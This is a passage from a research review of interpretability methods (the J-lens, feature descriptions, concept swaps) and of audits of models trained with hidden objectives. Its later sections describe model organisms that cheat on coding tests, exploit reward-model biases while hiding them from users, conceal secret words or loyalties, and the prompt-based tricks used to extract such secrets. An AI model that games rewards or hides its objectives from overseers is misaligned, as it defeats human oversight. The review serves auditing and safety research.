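Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested how often this matters. They sampled 9,600 SAE features from three open models and 2,560 neurons from another. For each one, a language model wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

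- the texts that made the feature fire most strongly
- the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens when the researchers put the feature's direction through the final rescaling and the unembedding, which amounts to a logit lens on the feature
- the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers forced the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text.

The last method is related to the J-lens, since both average a direction's effect on the output over many contexts. But it applies a large push along the direction, whereas the J-lens uses the slope for a tiny one.

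Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, another model wrote sentences that should activate the feature and neutral sentences that should not. The description passed if the first group activated the feature more strongly. For the output test, a judge model read three sets of text and had to pick the one that fitted the description. One of the sets had been written while the researchers amplified the feature. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

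Input-based descriptions did better than output-based ones on the input test but worse on the output test. On the output test for features in Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time with input-based descriptions and 56.5% with output-based descriptions from the logit lens. On the input test for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, input-based descriptions passed 85.6% of the time and logit-lens descriptions 71.2%. Descriptions that combined input and output evidence generally did best, but the judge was still right only about 66% of the time for residual-stream features.

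One feature fired mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promoted words about war, which suggests it is a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A lens that showed "war" would be reading the feature correctly, but an auditor who saw only that word might think the model was considering violence.

The researchers also compared 100 pairs of feature descriptions by hand. In each pair, one description was based on texts that made the feature fire and the other on its logit-lens tokens. The two descriptions matched in 41% of pairs. In 23%, the token-based description was a broader version of the same idea, and in another 23% the two described different parts of the feature's role. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

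The words a feature promotes can also help researchers find what makes it fire. In some Gemma-2 dictionaries, up to 29% of the features never fired on the reference texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these features and built prompts from their output descriptions and tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the feed-forward ones. In 73% of the successes, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

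This suggests that the words a residual-stream feature promotes are often also words that activate it. The evidence is weaker than the 62% makes it look, because each feature was tested on about 1,600 prompts and needed to fire on only one. Activations near the start of a text can also be unusually large, so some features may have responded to the word's position rather than the word itself.

This distinction matters when choosing a feature to steer a model, because an accurate description of what makes a feature fire can still give little idea of what amplifying it will do. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which neurons had no causal influence on the concepts named in their input-based labels. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) instead uses a feature's downstream connections to predict whether it will steer behaviour.

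Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, apply the same distinction to neurons, using the J-lens. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read that vector to see what the neuron contributes.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which connects two topics that seem unrelated from the inputs alone. The automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

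This neuron acts through negative activations, so it adds its vector with the sign reversed. "John" would therefore be near the bottom of the vector's own list, and a reader who checked only the top would miss it. In the census, $\kappa$ is equally high whether a feature strongly promotes a few words or strongly suppresses them, because raising a deviation to the fourth power removes its sign.

### How good a yardstick is an SAE?

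Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE feature may mix readable and unreadable content that a better method would separate. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share $p$ of the variance in a feature's token scores comes from a readable part with kurtosis $\kappa_r$, and the rest comes from independent scores that follow a bell curve. The mixture then has

$$\kappa = p^2 \kappa_r$$

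If half the variance came from the "limit" feature, $\kappa$ would fall from 20.9 to 5.2. If a tenth did, $\kappa$ would be 0.2, lower than the loop variable's 0.3. But in the earlier example with five extreme tokens, those tokens would still be about 8 standard deviations above the average. The highest of 100,000 scores drawn from a bell curve is usually about 4.4 above, so the five tokens would easily top the list. The census could therefore class a feature as unreadable even when the right word is easy to see in its J-lens tokens.

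The result also depends on which dictionary the researchers train. According to *The Story So Far*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, different teams' dictionaries gave different maps of a model and generally failed to outperform simpler methods. The disagreement is the more serious problem for a count of readable features, because their share could change with the dictionary even if the model stayed the same. Poor performance on practical tasks doesn't by itself invalidate the count, since a dictionary could be a fair sample of a model's contents and still be worse at detection than a probe trained for the task.

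Interest in complete dictionaries has also declined at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of breaking models down into interpretable parts towards research that can help with safety sooner.

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model and do not depend on a second round of training. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That suggests mixing may be less of a problem for neurons than their varied inputs imply. But this figure is not the share of neurons with a readable word, so it can't replace the 15%. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons usually identified harmful text less well than classifiers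 trained on labelled examples.

Other recent work describes neurons in phrases or sentences rather than single words. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does this for the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on relatively few strong activations. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out, and closely related passages would be a harder test.

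In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study neurons directly without first training an SAE. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which Cammarata estimates that nearly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. (A pole seems to be the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) Nanda objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still seem to combine different meanings.

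The disagreement affects how to interpret the 15%. A judge model can use "the loop variable in a loop that counts down" as easily as "limit", but a vocabulary lens has no entry for the longer description. If Cammarata is even roughly right, much of what a lens misses may be describable, but not in one token. The comparison is loose because it is between neurons in Qwen and SAE features in Claude.

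## Interventions: is the content a lens shows the content the model uses?

A lens can show the right word even if the model doesn't use the representation the lens reads. Claude might represent "spider" along the direction that the J-lens reads, but compute the number of legs from another copy of the same information. Researchers test this by changing the activation along that direction and checking whether the answer changes.

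### Swapping spider for ant

Gurnee and colleagues mainly use a coordinate swap. Let $v_s$ and $v_a$ be the J-lens directions for "spider" and "ant" at one layer. One can write the activation $h$ as

$$h = c_s v_s + c_a v_a + r$$

where $r$ is at right angles to both directions. The numbers $c_s$ and $c_a$ are the spider and ant coordinates. The swap exchanges them and leaves $r$ alone:

$$h' = c_a v_s + c_s v_a + r = h + (c_s - c_a)(v_a - v_s)$$

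For example, suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_a = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.3, 0.4, 7)$. The coordinates are 3 and 0.5, and the swapped activation is $(2.3, 2.4, 7)$. Taking the inner product of $h$ with each direction would give 3.3 and 2.3, which overstates the "ant" coordinate because the two directions are not orthogonal.

The researchers make the swap at every token position across a range of layers and let the rest of the network run as usual. This swap changed Claude's answer on the leg-counting prompt from 8 to 6.

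Other swaps changed more than a looked-up fact. Claude ended a couplet with "the coming fight", but when the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. In another prompt, Claude saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, read that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. The lens showed "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these two directions reversed Claude's choice in both cases, even though it answered only with a letter.

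Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 two-hop prompts, which require one unstated concept to reach the answer. They swapped that concept for another picked at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often on all three models.

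### Could the ant direction contain the answer?

The direction for "ant" might overlap with the direction for "6". If so, the swap would have changed the answer directly, whether or not Claude used the animal.

To test whether the animal swap worked only through an overlap with the number, the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier (the median for Sonnet 4.5), which suggests that Claude uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

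The same comparison helps test Nanda's worry that pairs such as France and Paris are linearly related, so that the model never takes two separate steps. If so, swapping France would work about as well as swapping Paris. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate worked significantly better, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely there.

Nanda's team got a different result when it repeated the two-hop test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that too many of the facts were easy pairs of this kind. That may be right, but the two-hop evidence for a separate intermediate step still comes only from Claude. The team's swaps worked on multilingual prompts, had a weak effect on which item the model named from a category, and failed on poetry and arithmetic. In Davide and Collovà's experiment on Minerva,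 removing the J-lens direction for a false name corrected some answers. This is independent evidence that these directions matter, but the false name was in the prompt, so it was not an unspoken intermediate.

Arithmetic in Claude is harder to explain by overlap. Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 49 to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens shows the intermediate results 21 and 42, as well as the word "doubled".

| Swap | Claude's new top answer | Calculation it fits |
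|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The direction for 63 produced different answers depending on which number it replaced. If it simply contained an answer, it should have produced the same one both times. The result is consistent with later layers carrying out the remaining steps on whatever value was present.

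A test on Opus 4.5 that did not use J-lens directions gave a consistent result. The researchers averaged activations over many prompts in which an intermediate result had a given value, then added the difference between two such averages at one layer at a time. Changing the intermediate result 21 altered the answer only around 71% of the way through the network, and changing 42 did so only around 79%. The J-lens had shown each number at about the depth where changing it altered the answer.

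However, swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect on Sonnet's answer, so the first addition seems to happen outside the directions that the lens reads.

### Splitting a concept in two

These swaps show that word directions can change an answer, but not that the model mainly relies on them, since a direction the lens cannot read might have the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens and compared the part of each vector the lens can read with the rest.

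To get a vector for a concept, the researchers took Claude's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space component of this vector, built from up to 16 J-lens directions, accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

The researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They tried to replace Claude's choice with another item by swapping along one of the two parts of the concept vector. They counted a swap as successful when the new item reached the top five outputs.

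They ran a similar test on unstated intermediates, using 90 two-hop prompts. To get a vector for China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it. They used up to 25 J-lens directions this time, and the J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. They counted a trial as a success if the answer fitting the replacement ranked first.

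| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-hop answers |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space component of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row reports a test of whether the rest of the vector works by bringing the new concept into the J-space at a later layer. When the researchers prevented this by repeatedly resetting the relevant J-lens coordinates to their values from an ordinary run, most of the remaining effect disappeared.

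This is the best evidence that the lens reads something the model uses, but in the naming test the researchers rescaled every push to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the rest of the vector, so equal pushes exaggerate its relative weight nearly fourfold. The 59% therefore measures how much effect a push in that direction can have, which may differ from the component's effect in an ordinary run. However, in a related test, the researchers injected a concept into Claude's activations and asked Claude what it detected. The part outside the J-space produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

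The other complication is that holding the J-space fixed both blocks a route and keeps supplying the original concept. If the prompt implies China and the researchers insert France, resetting the coordinates restores China at every layer. The drop to 6% shows that the answer usually follows the J-space when the J-space and the rest carry different concepts. It leaves open whether the rest could affect the answer if the J-space held no competing concept. Without the reset, the rest changed 28% of answers, which supports the sceptic's claim that models use information outside the vocabulary directions. In these tasks, that information seems to pass into the vocabulary directions before it affects the answer.

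### Tasks that ignore the word

Swapping the language label gives a different result. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. They also swapped the line-length count, changing every number in the forties to the matching number in the sixties. The table shows one passage of each kind.

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
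|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |
| Say how long the lines are | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text at the same line width | Breaks at about the right column | No change |

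The pattern held across eight language passages and eleven line-width passages. An auditor who saw "Spanish" in the lens while Claude continued the passage could have correctly inferred that Claude represented the language, but would have been wrong to infer that the continuation depended on that representation.

The result shows that the continuation did not depend on the label at the question's tokens. It is weaker evidence that the continuation used no J-space content anywhere, because the researchers made the swap only at those tokens and not in the passage. Claude could have picked up the language directly from the Spanish words, perhaps through the same kind of direction at those earlier positions.

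The line-width swap covered every position, so it avoids this problem. But no number words appeared in the lens while Claude was breaking lines, and a swap changes the activation only in proportion to $c_s - c_a$, so it does almost nothing if both coordinates are near zero. The unchanged line breaks confirm what the lens readings had already suggested, that the count Claude used was not in the number-word directions.

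The first-letter task is better evidence for the lens. Claude never wrote a number, yet the lens showed number words at more positions than when Claude had to state the length, and changing them changed the letter. So the lens can fail to show a count in one task but show the same count in another, where the answer depends on it.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that survive a swap automatic and the others flexible. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the paper, see a close parallel with people, who can do practised tasks without conscious attention. But Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that does not need the J-space, in which case automatic tasks would survive the swap by definition.

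A prediction made before the experiment would be more convincing, and there is one preliminary example. People seem to need conscious access to learn a link between two events separated by a gap. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, the Anthropic team ran a similar test on a model, using sequences in which the first word determined the last (for example, "violin" determined "river"). Suppressing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when other words separated the pair, but not when they were adjacent.

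### Removing the most active words

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see what the J-space does more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop Claude from writing its answer.

Accuracy on two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the band was widest, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The researchers then tested fourteen tasks on Sonnet 4.5.

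- Scores barely moved on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment, grammatical acceptability, finding the odd word out, and extracting an answer from a passage.
- Scores fell well below those of the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 on two-hop reasoning, analogies, open trivia questions, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, and writing sonnets.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse and classify text without the J-space but needs it to form an abstract picture of the context and write from it. The format of the tasks might explain some of the difference. In the tasks the model can still do, the answer is a label or something already in the prompt, while the others require it to come up with the words itself, which removing word directions could disrupt more directly. Exempting the most likely next tokens from the removal protects only the next word, and a translation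 also depends on words further ahead.

Factual questions fit this alternative. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that do not need the J-space, yet the ablation hurt open trivia questions and not multiple-choice ones. (Some trivia questions may need more than one step.)

Results on school maths problems suggest the opposite. The ablation harmed Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though the working required many more words. Format alone does not explain this difference. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down the intermediate results meant Claude didn't have to hold them internally.

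They also looked for attention heads that copy J-lens directions from one position to another. When they disabled the best 1% of such heads in the middle layers, Claude's rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, disabling the copying heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The copying heads seem to help carry content the model can report while having little effect on ordinary prediction.

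### Is the argument circular?

The J-lens finds directions by their average effect on output, so showing that those directions affect output may prove nothing new. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise a version of this objection in their commentary, pointing out that the lens would be expected to pick out influential directions even if they had little else in common. They still regard the paper's main finding as significant and far from predictable.

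The J-lens is defined so that a small push along a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write that word. Swapping soccer for rugby should therefore make Claude name rugby almost by definition. The definition also explains much of the gap between 59% and 5% in the naming test, because the researchers had removed from the weaker component the directions that promote the relevant words.

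The definition does not guarantee that a push towards "ant" will produce "6". It also does not predict that 63 will lead to 70 in one place and 133 in another. Those results require later layers to use the swapped concept in a way that suits the prompt. The objection therefore weakens the naming results much more than the reasoning results.

In one experiment, Claude read sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one. If the J-lens direction for "France" only made Claude more likely to write "France", removing it should make the word less likely in both cases.

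Removing the direction for France in the later middle layers made Claude less able to name France. Removing it in the earlier ones left that ability almost unchanged, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. Removing the direction for another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Claude apparently uses the early representation to work out what not to say, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a lens only shows words the model is preparing to write.

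A narrower form of the objection remains, because later layers might rely heavily on a direction whose effects on words vary from text to text. Those effects would cancel in the J-lens average, and the split would put the direction outside the J-space. The gap between 61% and 28% may therefore come partly from comparing directions that have large, consistent effects with all the others, whether or not words have anything to do with it. A fairer comparison would choose directions by their effect on later activations, without using the vocabulary, and check whether the J-space component still did better.

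Circularity is also harder to rule out when the model writes a long answer. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it without asking for reflections. When it reported on software bugs that it appeared to have made up, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the untrained model's score.

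This suggests that the training worked through those directions. But the words that training had made more prominent in the lens included "honestly" and "truth", which an honest report may well contain. Removing their directions could have made a confession harder to write without changing the reasoning behind it. Nanda makes a similar point about interventions on sampled text in general, noting that one changed word can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

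### What a failed swap means

If a lens shows a word but swapping it changes nothing, the model may be computing outside the vocabulary directions. Alternatively, the swap may have missed the direction the model uses, or been too weak. The largest set of swaps includes examples that fit each explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues took prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and swapped the model's France direction for its China direction in the same way each time. Claude gave China's capital and language, which suggests that several different circuits read the same direction. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials overall. It worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, sometimes for months, rarely for animals, and in none of the 48 trials for number words.

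Swaps were more likely to succeed when the original concept's direction was strongly present beforehand, and that presence was weakest for number words. The method partly explains this relationship. When $c_s$ is barely larger than $c_a$, the swap makes only a small change, so a failure is weak evidence about whether the model uses the concept. In many of the failures at normal strength, the expected answer appeared in the ranking but not in first place. Doubling the size of the change raised the number of successes from 76 to 101, so some swaps evidently failed because the change was too small.

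Numbers are a harder case. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may compute with small integers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that do not match the number tokens. The arithmetic swaps complicate both explanations, because they worked for 21 and 42 but not for 4 and 17. Claude may use word directions for numbers it has worked out and another format for numbers it reads in the prompt, although country swaps worked very well even though it read "France" in the prompt. A better test would build vectors for the small numbers from average activations and swap those. If swapping the whole vector changed the answer and swapping only its J-space component did not, that would be good evidence that the model computes outside the word directions.

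For longer names, a poor match is part of the problem. Swapping J-lens directions worked much less often when the concept took several tokens to write, while swapping template-lens directions worked about equally well at every length. With the template lens, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed Claude's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments, "tch" and "beeth", did not. Gong and colleagues also swapped Concept Lens directions for whole phrases, and the answers moved towards those that fitted the replacement. They used open models, so this result does not depend on access to Claude. When a J-lens swap fails on a long name, the model may well be using the concept in a form that a better lens could read.

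The choice of vocabulary can also determine which steps researchers can test. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does this mean". Nanda's team noticed that these tokens appeared in the J-lens when a sentence was ambiguous, such as at the end of a line that might be prose or verse. Pushing the activations away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise puns or keep a poem rhyming. Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one example after the push it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast.

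The evidence is preliminary. The team used only two prompts for each kind of ambiguity, and removing the directions had little effect, so the push may have disrupted something else. If the finding holds, a lens has shown a step in the model's processing that has no obvious one-word name in English. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies take the same step, but a single-token lens would have no entry for it.

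## Audits of models with planted secrets

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a concept and then checked whether a lens showed it. An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which concept to look for. To test whether a tool would help an auditor, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behaviour. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can tell whether an audit has found it.

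### A model that learned to cheat at coding

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model organism that MacDiarmid and colleagues had built. Its training began with synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. During reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, the model learned to cheat on many of them and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. A final round of safety training fixed its behaviour in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as a coding agent.

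The researchers compared the versions of the model saved after each of these three stages with a baseline that had gone through none. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the J-lens's top ten at the start of each reply.

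One request was for a program to check credit-card numbers. The researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that token. In the baseline, the lens showed "code", "request" and "prompt". In the other three versions, it showed words like "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". The same contrast held across the 40 requests, with essentially no deception words in the baseline. The signal was weaker over the first 20 tokens that the models wrote by themselves, and requests unrelated to coding produced no signal in any version.

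Neither the requests nor the replies contained any hint of deception, so these words do not seem to be ones the model was about to write. It is less clear that they show an intention to deceive the person who asked for the program, since that request had no test to cheat on. They are better evidence of a problem with the model than of a problem with this particular reply.

### A model that tries to please its graders

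The other organism, from Marks and colleagues, learned that reward models, which score a model's replies during training, have biases such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and replies that recommend bottled water. The organism caters to these biases and hides this from users.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the trained model with neutral questions, prompts that touched on one of the biases, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 at the start of the reply for all three kinds, even for "What is 17 times 23?" They appeared most often on prompts that touched on a bias, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the trained model.

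The J-lens clearly outperforms the logit lens here. That is encouraging for auditors, who may not know which prompts would bring out a hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest using the J-lens to screen models for misalignment introduced by training.

However, they knew which two words to count. The same lists consisted mostly of words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". Someone reading 25 words at each of 14 layers would have 350 entries to check for a single position, many of them repeats. An auditor might also take "bias" to mean prejudice rather than a flaw in a reward model. But most auditors would include "fake" and "fraud" in a list of suspicious words, so a screen for such words might well have caught the cheating model without inside knowledge.

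The result can depend heavily on which words researchers pick in advance, as it did in Donnelly and colleagues' test of evaluation awareness. A fairer way to screen a model would be to compare its full word lists with those of a clean version and see which words changed most.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The baselines gave almost no false alarms across many prompts, but each organism had only one baseline. Two baselines are too few for an auditor to estimate how many harmless models would show such words.

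### Did the training plant the words?

In the cheating model, the deception words were already common after training on the documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning on coding in which the model learned to cheat regularly. The lens may therefore have been picking up the subject of the documents.

The same problem affects "reward" and "bias", because the organism's training documents discussed a made-up University of Oxford paper called *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*. (RLHF is a method for training models on human feedback.)

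Some evidence suggests that the signal also reflects behaviour. In the cheating model, the signal grew when reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat and shrank after safety training. A useful control would be a model trained on documents that describe the same tricks but condemn them. If "fake" and "secretly" were just as common in the lens's output for that model, the lens would be showing what the model had read about, whether or not it was inclined to cheat.

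It would also help to test a secret that the training text never states. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) did this with a guessing game called Taboo, in which a model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. When the word was "smile", an SAE feature for it was strongly active at several tokens in a reply that never used it. In the logit lens, the secret word often had a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. The study averaged these probabilities at layer 32 and used the top tokens as guesses. But it chose that layer because the secret often appeared there, which an auditor would not know.

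In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Taboo models on the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". The secret word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompts, so the models had to infer it from the hints. In an early draft of the study, tools that read activations did very well on these models. The researchers then realised that training on a small, narrow dataset had biased the activations towards the secret, which made it unrealistically easy to find. After they retrained the models with at least ten times as much unrelated chat data mixed in, no tool did well when the auditor asked for the word directly.

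Training can therefore leave an artificial trace of a word even if the word never appears in the data. This could also explain why the reward-bias model showed "reward" and "bias" on a question about multiplication. A production model's training is much more varied, so a hidden objective might not leave such a constant trace.

### Reading activations against asking cleverly

Cywiński and colleagues also compared tools on three kinds of secret. They told the auditor, a small language model, what kind of secret to look for, and gave it a conversation and the output of one tool.

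| Secret | How the model knows it | Auditor's task | Best result on direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Infers it from 300 training conversations | One guess | No tool did well |
| An instruction, such as "reply in Polish" | Decodes it from the prompt | Five guesses | Over 90% |
| The user's gender | Infers it from 500 training examples | Choose between two answers | Over 90% |

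The results above 90% came from tools that did not read activations. With one, the auditor wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With another, the auditor had the model write the user's side of the conversation, beginning with a phrase such as "Yes, it's:". The model had been trained to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant, and this training may not carry over when it writes as the user.

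These methods worked less well on the hidden word because training had strongly suppressed its English token. Asking for the word in another language helped considerably.

The logit lens and SAEs improved on the conversation alone for the instruction and the gender, but by less than these prompting methods. The researchers showed the auditor SAE features either as written descriptions or as the tokens most similar to each feature. They chose the features by multiplying each one's average strength by $\log(1/d)$, where $d$ is how often it fires in general, which gave less weight to features active on almost any text. The tokens helped the auditor more than the descriptions did, perhaps partly because a word or a gender is easy to express as a token.

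Reading activations worked better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use its secret to reply. When an auditor asks for the secret outright, the model can refuse without recalling it, so there may be nothing for a lens to find. Similarly, Claude's line-length count appeared as number words only when the task required a number. An auditor using a lens should therefore give the model work that depends on the suspected secret, which is harder to do without a particular suspicion.

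As a control, the same tools were applied to the models before their secret training, where they generally didn't help the auditor and sometimes misled it. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. So the auditor's improvement came mostly from the secret, not just from having a list of words.

The encoded instruction is the only secret here that takes several words to state, but a single token such as "Polish" reveals most of it. The contest therefore provides little evidence about secrets that have no such keyword.

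### Describing an activation in sentences

A vocabulary lens can list "reward" and "bias", but it cannot state how they are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that can. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The other copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average error

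$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must carry much of the activation's information. This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered that share only slightly, so there was little sign of a private code.

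The descriptions contain many false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. An NLA also takes much more compute than a lens, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation, while a lens needs little more than a matrix multiplication.

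The researchers tested NLAs on a version of the reward-bias model. The made-up Oxford paper listed 52 biases, and further training had taught the model to act on 47 of them. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. To succeed, it had to show that the model represented its odd habits as ways to exploit documented flaws in reward models, so finding a habit such as adding chocolate was not enough.

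- With an NLA and conversation, the auditor could win without seeing any training data. It typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions across the reply, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".
- SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up. They had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea.
- The NLA also raised the success rate when the auditor could search all the training data. When the auditor could search only the pretraining data, which included the documents about the Oxford paper, it found them almost immediately and the NLA added nothing.
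- The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the auditor found. It mainly helped to explain them.

The SAE's failure suggests an advantage of the J-lens. An SAE trained on general text is unlikely to learn a feature for an idea that rarely appears there. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, auditors with an SAE succeeded on this task only when its training data included the planted documents. The J-lens has a direction for "reward" and another for "bias", however rare the combination is. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no result for a vocabulary lens on this task, and counting two words chosen in advance is much easier than working out the root cause. There has therefore been no fair comparison of the J-lens and the NLA on this model.

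The choice of layer makes the NLA's success harder to interpret. The researchers trained the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they trained one two-thirds of the way through, its output never mentioned reward models, though it often mentioned individual biases. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have to try several layers, which would be expensive.

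The grading may also have helped, because the researchers changed the earlier study's rubric to credit evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable, since the old rubric had undervalued such evidence, but it favours tools that produce it. They calibrated the automatic grader against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

Finally, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights contained what the model had learned about the Oxford paper. It might have mentioned reward models even if the activation encoded only a chocolate recipe. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, because that verbalizer presumably contained the same knowledge. A more direct test would be to give the verbalizer activations from a clean model and see whether it still mentioned reward-model bias. The result would matter less to an auditor who only wants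 to know what a model has learned than to someone studying what it represents at a given token.

### Secrets with no single word

Many behaviours that worry auditors are attitudes or habits, which a single token does not capture. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. The behaviours include excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator audited the models with various sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model under study, so prompting did best here, as it did in the contest over secret knowledge.

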